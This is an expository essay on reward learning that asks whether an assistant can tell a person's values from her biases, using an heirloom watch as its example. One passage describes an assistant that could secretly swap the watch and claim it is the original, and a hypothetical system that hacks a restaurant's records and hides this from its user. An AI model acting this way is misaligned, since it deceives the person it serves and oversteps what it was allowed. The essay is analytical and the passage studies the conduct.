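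The sterilized sweater also kept most of its price. In the earlier study by Gjersoe and colleagues, Americans scored an exact copy of Kennedy's sweater 64 percent lower than the original. The two studies used different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of what people pay for remains after sterilization. The average fall of 14.5 percent could mean that everyone reduced their bids a little, or that a minority reduced theirs a lot while the rest ignored the treatment, so Ana's assistant could learn little about Ana from it.

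*Transforming Celebrity Objects* tested what happens when part of a celebrity's belongings is replaced. People thought an object kept its special worth only if its parts or material had touched the celebrity directly. The paper concludes that people treat an essence as a residue that stays where the owner left it, not as a germ that can spread to new parts. This counts against the version of contagion in which the essence spreads. But it fits a plain interest in history equally well, because the celebrity never touched the replacement parts.

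### Originals that nobody wore

People prefer an original to a perfect copy even when no admired person ever touched the original, so contagion can't explain the whole preference. On the 100-point scale used by Gjersoe and colleagues, Americans gave a moon rock 79.8 and its exact copy 49.0. They gave a dinosaur bone 83.6 and its copy 43.9.

Contagion also fits the cultural comparison badly. Indians again put a smaller premium on a celebrity's sweater when the researchers repeated the study with 609 new people, who imagined a sweater belonging to their favorite living celebrity. Yet Gjersoe and colleagues cite research in which Indian adults worried about contamination from organ transplants more widely than Americans did, and Hindu children were more sensitive to contagion than American children. If a belief in contagion drove the premium, Indians should probably have put a larger one on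 the sweater.

One weakness of these studies is that participants knew the market value of the original and had to estimate the copy's value in dollars. Some of the gap between the two may therefore reflect what they thought a dealer would pay. In the first study, though, the answers about personal appeal followed the dollar figures closely, so resale value is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Some researchers have responded to cases like these by widening the idea of contagion. Chan and colleagues mention a study of the Beatles' White Album, whose first pressing had about three million numbered copies. Copies with low numbers sell for more, which the researchers attributed to their being closer in time to the album's creators. Other researchers argue that even a piece of music can pick up something from the intentions of whoever made it. The wider the idea, the less it differs from the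 claim that people care where things come from. That claim predicts all these results whether or not caring is a mistake. Someone who prefers the real moon rock need not believe anything false about it, so we could call her biased only if we said that an object's origin can never matter in itself.

### Telling buyers that no trace of the owner remains

Even a better experiment would look decisive only to someone who already assumes a lot about people, as Armstrong argued about his chocolate auction.

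He adds that a model that treats the bidder as fully rational will always be simpler than the true mixture of preferences and biases, however many tests we run. This claim relies on something like Conjecture 9, which is unproved. His point about tacit assumptions doesn't depend on that conjecture, and we can check the point against a test that seems less ambiguous than sterilizing.

Sterilizing changes the sweater as well as what buyers believe about it. Suppose instead that an auctioneer sells, unaltered, a sweater that a singer wore for years but that has since been washed so many times that a laboratory can find no trace of her on it. The auctioneer tells only half of the bidders about the laboratory's report. If people pay for an imagined essence, it seems the report should lower their bids to the price of an ordinary sweater. If they value the sweater's history, the report should make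 no difference, because the singer still wore it.

Each result has another explanation:

| | If the preference is a value | If the preference is a bias |
|---|---|---|
| The report lowers the bid | The bidder wanted the singer's physical traces and has learned that they are gone | The bidder falsely believed that the wool held something of the singer's character, and the report corrected her |
| The report leaves the bid unchanged | The bidder wants what the singer wore | The bidder thinks laboratories can't detect an essence, or she bids out of a habit that no report affects |

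The simple reading of the test leaves out two of these four bidders. It depends on assuming that nobody wants physical traces for their own sake, that bidders believe the laboratory and take "no trace" to cover whatever they imagined was there, and that a mistaken bidder will change her bid once she knows the facts. It also depends on the report having no side effects, such as making people worry about resale or feel silly for bidding so high. These assumptions are reasonable for many people, but we can't get them from the bids.

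The test can still change an observer's mind, and how it does so depends on what she assumed beforehand. Imagine two observers who both start out thinking that value and bias are equally likely. They differ only in how they divide each half:

| Kind of bidder | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Values the traces | 5 percent | 35 percent |
| Has a false belief about traces | 35 percent | 5 percent |
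| Values the history | 45 percent | 15 percent |
| Has a stubborn bias | 15 percent | 45 percent |

If a bidder hears the report and doesn't change her bid, she must be one of the last two kinds. The first observer had assigned 45 percent to the kind with the value and 15 percent to the kind with the bias, so the first observer is now 75 percent confident that the preference is a value. The second observer had assigned 15 and 45 percent, so his confidence in value falls to 25 percent. If the bid had dropped, the first observer's confidence in value would have fallen to 12.5 percent and the second's would have risen to 87.5 percent. Both observers reason correctly, but the same bid changes their confidence in opposite directions.

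More tests would rule out some explanations for a bid without settling whether it reflects a bias or a value. An experimenter could ask the bidder whether she believes the laboratory, or explain the report to her again a week later. If she believes and understands it and still bids the same, we can rule out distrust of laboratories. She may still want what the singer wore, or she may have a bias that no explanation corrects, and we would expect the same bid at the next auction in either case.

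## Assumptions built into a reward learner

An assistant can't leave the question open, because it needs some figure for what provenance is worth to Ana before it ships or replaces the watch. That figure depends partly on what programmers decide before the program receives any record of her behavior. They decide which facts about an object the reward may depend on, how competent to assume people are, and which examples to train the program on. These look like technical decisions, and few programmers would have heirlooms in mind when making them.

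### What the program records about an object

Inverse reinforcement learning programs rarely consider every possible reward function. The designer usually lists some *features* of an object or situation, and the program learns how much weight each feature has. For a watch, the features might be accuracy, condition and style. If φ(*x*) is the list of features of an object *x*, and θ is the list of weights, the reward for having *x* is

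*R*(*x*) = θ · φ(*x*),

which means that the program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the features cover only what someone could perceive or measure in the watch today. Then φ is the same for the original and the duplicate, and so is *R*, whatever the weights are. The program therefore cannot represent account A, on which Ana values provenance at 60 euros. It can only fit account B, which gives provenance no value and attributes the whole 60 euros to the planner. The designer's choice of features settles this before Ana makes any bids.

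If the planner also allows only random errors, the program predicts that Ana will take each watch half the time. If she picks her father's watch ten times out of ten, the program gives that record a probability of 1 in 1,024, and changing the weights cannot raise that probability.

Economists have another interpretation of choices that a model can't explain. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person who always takes the best option can seem to choose at random because she knows facts that the researcher did not record. On this interpretation, the unexplained part of Ana's bid reflects something she values and the researcher can't see. Under a standard assumption about the unrecorded part, these models give the same choice probabilities as noisy rationality, so the formula is compatible with both interpretations. Neither fits Ana very well, because her preference is steady and both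 usually treat the unexplained part as a new random draw each time.

A missing feature can also make a program give weight to the wrong feature. Suppose Ana also keeps her grandmother's dented kettle and her mother's faded scarf, and turns down new ones. A program with a feature for wear but none for provenance can fit this record by giving wear a high weight. It will then predict that she would be just as happy with the duplicate watch, which has the same scratches. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar mistake in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning. Someone goes to a café without knowing it has closed, and a program that assumes she knew infers that she wanted a walk.

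The obvious remedy is to include history in the state. Standard models assume that reward depends only on the present state and action. Lambert notes that this limits what they can express in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback. But a state can contain a record of the past. For Ana, one yes-or-no entry per object, recording whether her father wore it, might be enough. Winding the watch leaves the entry at "yes". Exchanging the watch for the duplicate changes the entry to "no", and nothing she does to the duplicate afterwards will change it back.

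The programmer also has to decide which other events change the entry. Suppose she assumes that a new strap turns "yes" into "no". If Ana had the strap replaced, the program will infer that she doesn't care much about provenance, when she may think that a watch with a new strap is still her father's.

Including an object's history in a model can take a lot of computation. Ten yes-or-no entries about its past multiply the number of states by 1,024, and Rawat and Rust explain that the work of solving such models can grow exponentially with the number of variables, although neural networks sometimes help. Programmers therefore have a reason to leave provenance out whether or not it matters to anyone.

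Leaving out the provenance feature also makes the inference look less ambiguous, because fewer reward functions remain to choose from. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, suggest that restricting the possible rewards might prevent some errors, but warn that the true reward has to be among those that remain. A program without the feature gives an unambiguous answer about Ana's watch, but that answer is wrong if account A is true.

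A designer could also record evidence of provenance instead of provenance itself. At the auction, Ana relies on what the auctioneer tells her. The feature could be "this is her father's watch" or "someone has told Ana that this is her father's watch". In a record of honest sales the two always agree, so the program will predict her bids equally well with either. They differ once the assistant starts to act. An assistant using the second feature could save 30 euros by buying the duplicate and telling Ana that it is the original.

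The computer scientist Anca Dragan gives a hypothetical case in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She asks a system to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The system hacks the restaurant's records and puts her name on someone else's reservation. She sees that she has a table and approves, because she can't see how the system got it.

If the program records provenance correctly, its reward function can give provenance some weight or none. Accounts A, B and C are then all possible again, and the program needs an assumption about the planner to choose between them.

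### Noisy rationality and pairwise comparisons

The most common such assumption is noisy rationality. If *V*(*a*) is the value of an option *a*, the probability that a person chooses it is

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(β*V*(*a*)).

The number β measures how reliably she chooses. When β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. With only two options, *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

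*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)])).

This pairwise form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is the usual one for fitting a reward function to votes on chatbots' answers.

Suppose β is 0.05 per euro and Ana repeatedly gets to choose between the two watches for free. If the original is worth 60 euros more to her, then β times the difference is 3, and she should take the original about 95 percent of the time. The program reverses this calculation. From a record in which she takes the original 95 percent of the time, it infers a difference of about 59 euros.

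The program would infer the same difference if Ana took the original out of habit, because noisy rationality treats any consistent error as a preference. So when provenance is among the features, noisy rationality implies account A, again before Ana has chosen anything. If she takes the original every time, the best-fitting difference has no upper limit, and the designer has to impose one.

Assuming the wrong β does little harm. Someone who set it at 0.1 would infer a difference of about 29 euros instead of 59, but would also halve everything else Ana values, so the ranking of her options would stay the same. (It would matter if the assistant compared the 29 euros with a real bill. Keeping the original costs 30 euros extra, so the assistant would replace it.)

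An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), worked out which other mistakes the assumption of noisy rationality can tolerate. If a person has at least a small chance of taking any action, a program that assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to find the right best actions exactly when, in every situation, the person is most likely to do what really is best for her. Her errors can otherwise follow any pattern. On account B, Ana doesn't meet this condition, because she usually keeps the original even though the duplicate is 30 euros better for her. The assumption that people are perfectly rational tolerates no mistakes at all.

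Language model training shows how much the choice of features matters under the same model of rationality. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and invites readers to judge which poem is better and which chatbot wrote it. A reward model that scores only the text must give two copies of the same poem the same score. If a reader prefers the copy her daughter wrote out, the model can only treat her votes as noise. If the text included the words "written by your daughter" above the poem, the same votes would give those words a positive reward. Lambert also mentions influences on people's votes that such models leave out, including how the options look on the screen and how their preferences shift over a long series of comparisons.

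### Inferring preferences together with listed biases

A program can allow for systematic errors if its designer describes them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers what a person values along with what she believes, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is prone to temptation.

A reward learner can model temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1 and steps of one day, 100 dollars now beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts as 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days counts as 3.44 and beats 100 dollars in 30 days, which counts as 3.23. Someone who discounts like this will plan to wait for the larger sum and then change her mind when the smaller one becomes available.

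In the main example from Evans and colleagues, a figure on a grid can walk to a vegetarian café or a donut store. Over three outings, she eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. A program that allows only for random errors infers that she prefers donuts, while one that also allows for temptation gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café. The researchers compared such inferences with human judgments. In one experiment, 120 people saw the figure take a route that suggested either giving in to temptation or avoiding it, after earlier outings on which she had seemed to prefer the café. In both cases, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

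This agreement shows that people share some of the assumptions built into the program, but it can't show that those assumptions are true. A figure on a grid has no preferences, so there is nothing to check the judges' answers against.

Adding one bias to those a reward learner considers can greatly change what it infers. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a program that assumes she is rational apart from noise is very confident that finishing the task isn't worth the trouble to her. A program that also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of this.

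Neither program includes essentialism among its possible explanations. The one by Evans and colleagues could explain Ana's choices only by her values, her beliefs about facts in its model, temptation or noise. Temptation can't explain a choice between two watches available at the same moment, and noise doesn't favor either watch. Unless its model allowed for people being wrong about hidden traces in steel, the program would have to infer that she values the original. It could infer an essentialist bias only if a programmer had included one as a possible explanation.

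Even then, the program might not learn anything about the new entry. It can detect temptation because a tempted person chooses differently when the donuts are close, though calling this an error still requires the normative assumption that the undiscounted values are the ones that count. But an essentialist bias that always adds 60 euros to the original predicts the same choices as essentialist value, so observing choices would leave the bias's probability where the programmer had set it.

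The programmer could instead describe a bias that predicts different choices than a value would, such as a premium that disappears once Ana has had a month to think. Her choices would then be evidence for or against that bias, but they would not be evidence against a bias that lasts.

### Learning from known rewards

A program could also learn people's biases from examples. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Perhaps the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. A program that assumes noisy rationality can't distinguish this explanation from the absurd one that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

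Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. In the easier version of their method, the network first receives examples of what a person did in tasks where her reward function is known, and learns how she turns rewards into behavior. The program then keeps this planner fixed and searches for the reward function that would make it produce her behavior in a new task. In the harder version, her reward functions are all unknown, so the program has to learn them together with the planner. It starts by assuming that she is close to optimal, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish someone who maximizes a reward from someone who minimizes its negative.

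Both versions assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. In their experiments, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network planned much less precisely than an exact calculation, and the loss from this imprecision was far larger than the gain from learning the planner.

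More recent work largely avoids this difficulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* uses no planner and instead trains a network to map behavior directly to reward. Each training example pairs records of what someone did with the true reward in a sample of states. On the small grid worlds that Shah and colleagues had tested on, the method recovered nearly all of the available reward for every kind of biased demonstrator.

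The method also worked with simulated robot arms. Schwarzer and colleagues trained their method on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. In one test, the demonstrator only reached toward the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. A robot that learned from the inferred reward still closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for a robot that received the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

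In a further test, demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, in some cases the mirror image of the real goal. The network learned to correct for this because the labels supplied information that behavior alone could not. The same behavior fits a goal and its opposite equally well.

Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, as the number of training examples grows, the inferred reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behavior. A policy that maximizes this average does as well, in expectation, as any policy could with the same evidence. The proof requires, among other things, that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds the best fit, and that new behavior comes from the same source as the examples.

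Suppose Ana's assistant had labeled examples of thousands of people who bid exactly as she does for an heirloom and its duplicate. The labels show that 70 percent of them value provenance at 60 euros and the other 30 percent at nothing. Since the bids are identical, the network can't separate the two groups, and its best output is the average, 42 euros. This would justify paying an extra 30 euros to keep the watch, although 42 euros is wrong for everyone in the set. More examples would bring the output closer to 42 without showing which group Ana belongs to.

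Somebody would have to find the true labels. The robots' labels came from the simulator, where programmers had written the reward functions. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate rewards without a simulator, and suggest occasional ratings, comparisons or facial expressions as possible sources. Ana's ratings and comparisons could contain the same bias as her bids. Her facial expressions would be even less useful for judging a secret exchange, since she wouldn't notice it.

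*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses simulated people partly because of this problem. If researchers asked volunteers for their reward functions and misunderstood the biases in their behavior or answers, they would record the wrong reward functions and have no way of finding out.

A researcher who pays people for their choices in a task knows their reward only if she assumes that provenance isn't part of it. Suppose she pays Ana 1 euro each time Ana tells the time from her father's watch and 2 euros each time she uses the duplicate. If Ana keeps using her father's watch, she gives up a euro every time, and a program that counted only the payments would learn that she has a bias. But using her father's watch may be worth more than a euro to her, in which case the payments are not her whole reward and the labels are wrong.

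This problem doesn't arise in ordinary games because they involve no heirlooms, but for the same reason they don't show how Ana's planner treats provenance. A theory about which mental processes express a person's values might let us get labels from other kinds of evidence, but it would be a further normative assumption.

### What a wrong model of people costs

Researchers have measured how much harm a wrong assumption about the planner can do, mostly with simulated people whose rewards they chose. Chan and colleagues generated 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions each, and gave the simulated people one of several biases, such as shortsightedness or an exaggerated sense of control. A program that treated these people as noisily rational sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its initial odds. But in many cases, a program that assumed the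 right kind of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

They also found that a known bias can make a person's reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever she wanted, so the program gained only 0.004 units of information about her reward out of a possible 1.386. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The program gained 0.696 units from her behavior, about half the maximum.

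Such gains depend on an accurate model of the bias. If the assistant somehow knew that a bias added exactly 60 euros to Ana's bids, it could subtract that amount and recover her reward function perfectly.

No model of people will ever be perfect, so the effect of small errors also matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that this effect can be large when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Even if the assumed model is almost right about what a person would do in every state and with every reward function, the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half of the largest possible. But the proof relies on an artificial person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions the program happened to record, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. They also prove that,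 under a condition on how smoothly behavior changes with reward, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model.

Their experiments support the more optimistic result. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate the players, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues started with a model of a nearly perfect player and gradually mixed in more of the real players' behavior. The program's estimate of the pad's position improved as the model improved, and they saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred reward.

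This helps designers who can tell whether their model is improving, as Hong and colleagues could because they knew where the pad was. With Ana's watch, the assistant can't tell how good its model is without already knowing what provenance is worth to her. Suppose again that β is 0.05 and she takes the original 95 percent of the time. If provenance is worth 60 euros to her, noisy rationality describes her almost perfectly. If it is worth nothing, a noisily rational person would take the original only half the time, and the model is badly wrong about her.

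Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward function, which excludes the ambiguity between accounts A and B from the start. Skalse and Abate (2024) object to this assumption and to how Hong and colleagues measure distance between reward functions. Under that measure, a reward function whose rewards are all tiny is close to its exact opposite, although the two favor opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead compare reward functions by how they rank policies. On this measure, if a model has behavior vary continuously with reward, as noisy rationality does, it cannot guarantee a roughly correct inference after even a tiny change in behavior.

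They prove a similar result about the discount factor. Suppose a reward function gives 9,900 points for entering a room and takes away 10,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty counts as 9,900 and cancels the bonus. A program that assumes 0.99 can therefore add both to the reward it infers without changing its predictions. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the penalty counts as only 9,800, and the inferred reward makes the room look 100 points better than it is. Because the bonus and penalty can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a distortion of this size.

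A wrong assumption about how actions change situations can have the same effect, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that both results will apply to most models of behavior. These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't imply that programs usually go this wrong, so they are compatible with what happened in Lunar Lander.

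*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes less competence at the start. It considers a person who is still learning to act well, so her early choices may be poor, and assumes either that her average regret shrinks toward zero or that her behavior approaches that of a noisily rational person who plans optimally. For several methods of inferring her reward, the paper proves either that the method has a guarantee or that no such guarantee is possible.

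This seems a sensible way to model someone learning Lunar Lander, who sees every crash. It would classify Ana's preference as a value if the preference lasted long enough, because by then she should have stopped making mistakes. But people learn from a mistake when they notice that something went worse than it could have. If Ana is mistaken about her father's watch, nothing will alert her. She won't find out what living with the duplicate would have been like, and she would feel no different if somebody secretly swapped the two. She could make the same mistake for the rest of her life, so a lasting preference is weak evidence that she holds a value.

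## Assumptions about which parts of a mind hold its values

So far Ana's assistant has only watched what she does. Two people can do the same thing by different mental steps, so an assistant that could see the steps might learn things about Ana that it can't learn from her bids. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this in an appendix about a poker player called Alice.

### Why Alice called

Alice is playing Bob at Texas Hold'em. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and she holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and lose the hand, but she calls to compare cards.

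She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and judge from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the programs can see which Alice wants money and which wants Bob.

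Watching other hands would also help us tell the two programs apart. If Bob had played nervously, the first program would still have called and the second would have folded. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but point out that this would rely on many normative assumptions about her, such as that she is trying to get what she wants.

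Reading the program also requires us to assume that the names in it mean what they seem to mean. If the number labeled "chance of winning" were really her chance of losing, the first program would belong to a woman who wants to lose. In philosophy, the *symbol grounding* problem is the question of what connects an internal symbol to the thing it stands for. The problem is harder for a brain, because its parts have no labels.

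### Seeing the parts and labeling them

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation. *White-box* knowledge adds the internal steps, as if we could run a program line by line but someone had replaced every name in it with a random string. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify which parts are the beliefs, which are the preferences and which select actions.

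We can know an agent's entire policy without knowing which program produces it, and we can know the program without knowing which parts to label beliefs or preferences. Many programs produce the same policy, some of them by pointless detours. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing among those programs, but not for choosing the labels. Suppose a diagram has two boxes, "beliefs" and "preferences", that both feed a third, "action selector". We could swap the first two labels without changing any of the connections. We could also redraw the boxes so that the first two only pass information along and the third contains everything else. That drawing is simpler because we don't have to specify where the real boundaries are, and it amounts to the indifferent planner again.

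To exclude such labelings, we have to say what preferences are like. Armstrong suggests, among other things, that they change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption would stop us from labeling Ana's memory of this morning's weather as a preference, but it wouldn't separate her values from her habits, which also change slowly.

A commenter raised the more basic objection that an agent's preferences might not be any part of it. They might instead be a function of many parts, which only an observer computes. A car's top speed, for example, depends on its engine, weight and shape, but it isn't a part that a mechanic could remove. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but he thought a labeling might still prove natural once people had worked out what they meant by "preferences".

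Another commenter defended separate modules because they make descriptions simpler. When two hockey teams switch ends after the first period, for example, it is much easier to describe what happens next if each team's goal is kept separate from its skills. Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description probably won't separate preferences from everything else. Their disagreement is similar to the one over Conjecture 9 and equally unresolved. For Ana, the objection means that a brain scan could find no "provenance" component even if she values provenance.

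### What Ana has in mind when she names a price

Some minds may be simple enough for a single assumption about their parts to separate value from bias. Armstrong designed such a mind for the person in his two film scenes, where a spinning wheel and the presence of nuts have the same effect on her offer for a chocolate bar. It consists of a *modeller* and an *assessor*, which both receive everything she sees and hears. When somebody asks her for a price, the modeller sends the assessor a list of the facts that matter. The assessor returns a price, and the modeller announces it.

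The list contains the question and whether the bar has nuts in the nuts scene, but only the question in the wheel scene. The assessor still returns £1 or £3 depending on the wheel, because it saw the film too, but the modeller has no record of that influence. Armstrong then assumes that facts the modeller doesn't pass on are irrelevant to the person's reward, so the wheel's effect is a bias. The taste for nuts is probably a preference, though the assumption doesn't guarantee this because it covers only the facts the modeller leaves out.

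Suppose Ana's mind works this way. If her list for the original is "steel, working, scratched, worn by my father", the extra 60 euros count as a value. If her list for each watch is just "steel, working, scratched", and the assessor returns 100 euros for one and 40 for the other because the auctioneer's words also reached it, the 60 euros count as a bias. She might then sincerely say that she bid more because the first watch looked nicer. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) cites research from 1977 which found that raters are unaware of the *halo effect*, the tendency for a general impression to influence their judgments of unrelated qualities.

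Armstrong also describes a mind with the lists reversed. It passes on the price from the wheel and leaves out the nuts, so its anchoring counts as a preference and its taste for nuts as a bias. This looks like an error in the test, but Armstrong accepts the result and replies that such a mind wouldn't be human. His reply is fair, but it means the test is useful only if we already know that human minds resemble his first design.

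I find a more ordinary case harder to dismiss. A woman always walks home past the house she grew up in and says, if asked, that she likes the trees. When a friend mentions the house, she realizes at once that it is the reason, and she is glad to know. Her modeller never passed on any information about the house, so the test classifies her detour as a bias. A defender could revise the test to count whatever her modeller *would* pass on after reflection. But the revised test depends on her opinion of herself rather than on how her mind produced the behavior.

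### Taking Ana's word about herself

*Beyond algorithmic equivalence* proposes relying on that opinion directly. An agent that makes long-term plans has to predict its own later choices, so it needs a model of itself. In the post's simplest example, a random number affects the prices an agent names, but the agent predicts its own prices as if the number had no effect. This self-model is wrong about the agent's behavior, but the post suggests it may still be right about the agent's values, in which case the number's effect is a bias.

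The next example makes a stronger case that the number's effect is a bias. The agent is now sometimes aware of the effect, and it can act in advance to prevent its future self from seeing the number. It does this whenever it is aware of the effect and never otherwise. An agent that blocks an influence on itself seems to regard that influence as a bias.

Similarly, if Ana asks the auctioneer not to tell her which watch is for sale, because she knows that hearing about her father will make her bid too much, her concern with provenance counts as a bias. If she asks for papers that prove which watch it is, it counts as a value.

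One commenter imagined a philosopher who uses heroin. His opinion on whether heroin gives him what he really wants may change repeatedly as he introspects, reads philosophy or looks at brain scans, even if the experience of taking it never changes. The result of the test would then change whenever his opinion did. The commenter considered using the opinion the philosopher would reach after thinking for a very long time, but worried that he might never settle on one, or that there might be no fact about which of his drives are values. The reply was that the matter is indeed indeterminate in principle, but that "we can make some good judgements in practice."

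People's judgments about themselves depend partly on how they are asked and what has happened to them, which is another reason not to treat self-models as final. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and in which some people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. People also have blind spots about their own biases.

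On account C, Ana grew up in a family that laughed at sentimental people, and she underbids for a watch whose provenance is worth 120 euros to her. Embarrassment might well lead her to ask the auctioneer not to mention the provenance. The test would then classify her attachment as a bias, when the bias is her embarrassment. We could ask whether she would also block the embarrassment, but embarrassment might influence that answer too.

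### Preferences that rest on a false belief

Neither test depends on whether Ana is right about the facts. Another option is to call a preference a bias if it depends on a false belief. Some economists similarly define a person's preferences as what she would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The false-belief test also fits the division into planner and reward function, in which beliefs belong to the planner.

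The test classifies Ana's preference as a bias only if she believes something false and would lose the preference if she stopped believing it. If she thinks the steel retains something of her father, and would bid only 40 euros if convinced it doesn't, the 60 euros are a bias. If she believes only that he wore this watch and not the other one, they are a value. To apply the test, the assistant would have to know what Ana believes and what she would do if she stopped believing it. Experiments such as the one with sterilized sweaters provide only indirect evidence about this, averaged over many people.

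The test can miss anchoring, a familiar bias. Someone may know that the wheel is random and has nothing to do with chocolate, and still offer £3 for a bar after the wheel stops at £100. She has no false belief about the wheel or the bar, so the test doesn't find a bias. A defender of the test can't simply reply that she falsely believes the bar is worth £3 to her, because the test was supposed to help us find out what it is worth to her. The same reply would let anyone call Ana biased by claiming that she falsely believes her father's watch is worth 100 euros to her. It would be better to limit the test to beliefs about ordinary facts and accept that it will miss some biases.

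Sometimes the assistant would also have to settle questions that people have argued about for centuries. If a man treasures his grandfather's prayer book because he believes his grandfather watches him use it, whether the assistant classifies his preference as a value or a bias would depend on its views about the afterlife.

### Three people who make the same bids

The tests can give different results for the same person. Three versions of Ana each bid 100 euros for the original and 40 for the duplicate.

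| Ana's state of mind | What she passes on | How she sees herself | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bids more because her father wore the watch, believes nothing false about it, and thinks her attachment is silly and tries to resist it | Value | Bias | Value |
| She bids more because she thinks the steel retains something of him, would lose interest if it didn't, and is happy to be like this | Value | Value | Bias |
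| She sees herself as someone who keeps family things and believes nothing false, but doesn't notice that the auctioneer's words raised her bid | Bias | Value | Value |

If keeping the original watch costs 30 euros extra, an assistant that uses only one of these tests will keep it for two of the three women and replace it for the third, and which woman loses her watch depends on the test. Combining the tests adds another normative assumption about how many must agree before something counts as a value. Requiring a majority would keep all three watches, and requiring unanimity would keep none.

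These disagreements may arise partly because "bias" refers to several different things. Armstrong points out that limited reasoning replaces the part of a mind that works out consequences, whereas weakness of will gives short-term preferences more weight than long-term ones. A prejudice has the same form as a preference, and people call it a bias because they would rather not have it. A test designed to detect one of these can easily miss another.

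### Two scenarios for learning how people read minds

People judge one another's preferences without choosing a test. They use what psychologists call *theory of mind*, our everyday way of reading beliefs and desires. An assistant that had learned it could judge Ana's preferences roughly as her friends do. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for teaching theory of mind to a program.

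In the optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias. These labels contain little information themselves, but they give the program a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then treat psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as information about preferences, rather than only as more human behavior to predict.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Brains reuse the same machinery for different purposes, and Armstrong mentions that moral concern about purity recycles part of the emotion of disgust. He also thinks anchoring is more like a taste than like hindsight bias or racial bias. In this scenario, a program could sort every labeled example correctly but make large errors on cases only slightly different from them. Correcting those errors would make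 it reliable on only a few more cases.

A more intelligent program would have the same problem. Armstrong illustrates this with a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn anything from it about what people want, a reader has to consider who Herodotus was, which wars he knew about and whether he was exaggerating, which already requires a theory of mind. The program might try to find and copy the part of the human brain that models other minds, but that part could be just as entangled with the rest of the brain.

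In the comments, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it would only if one also had a function that turned a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A difference between the two can reveal a bias, since people often approve of more patient choices than they make. Martin expected that a program would still need labels, but perhaps fewer. The comparison is promising for detecting biases due to temptation, but less so for Ana, who would probably disapprove of an exchange for the same reason she refuses one.

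### What language models have learned

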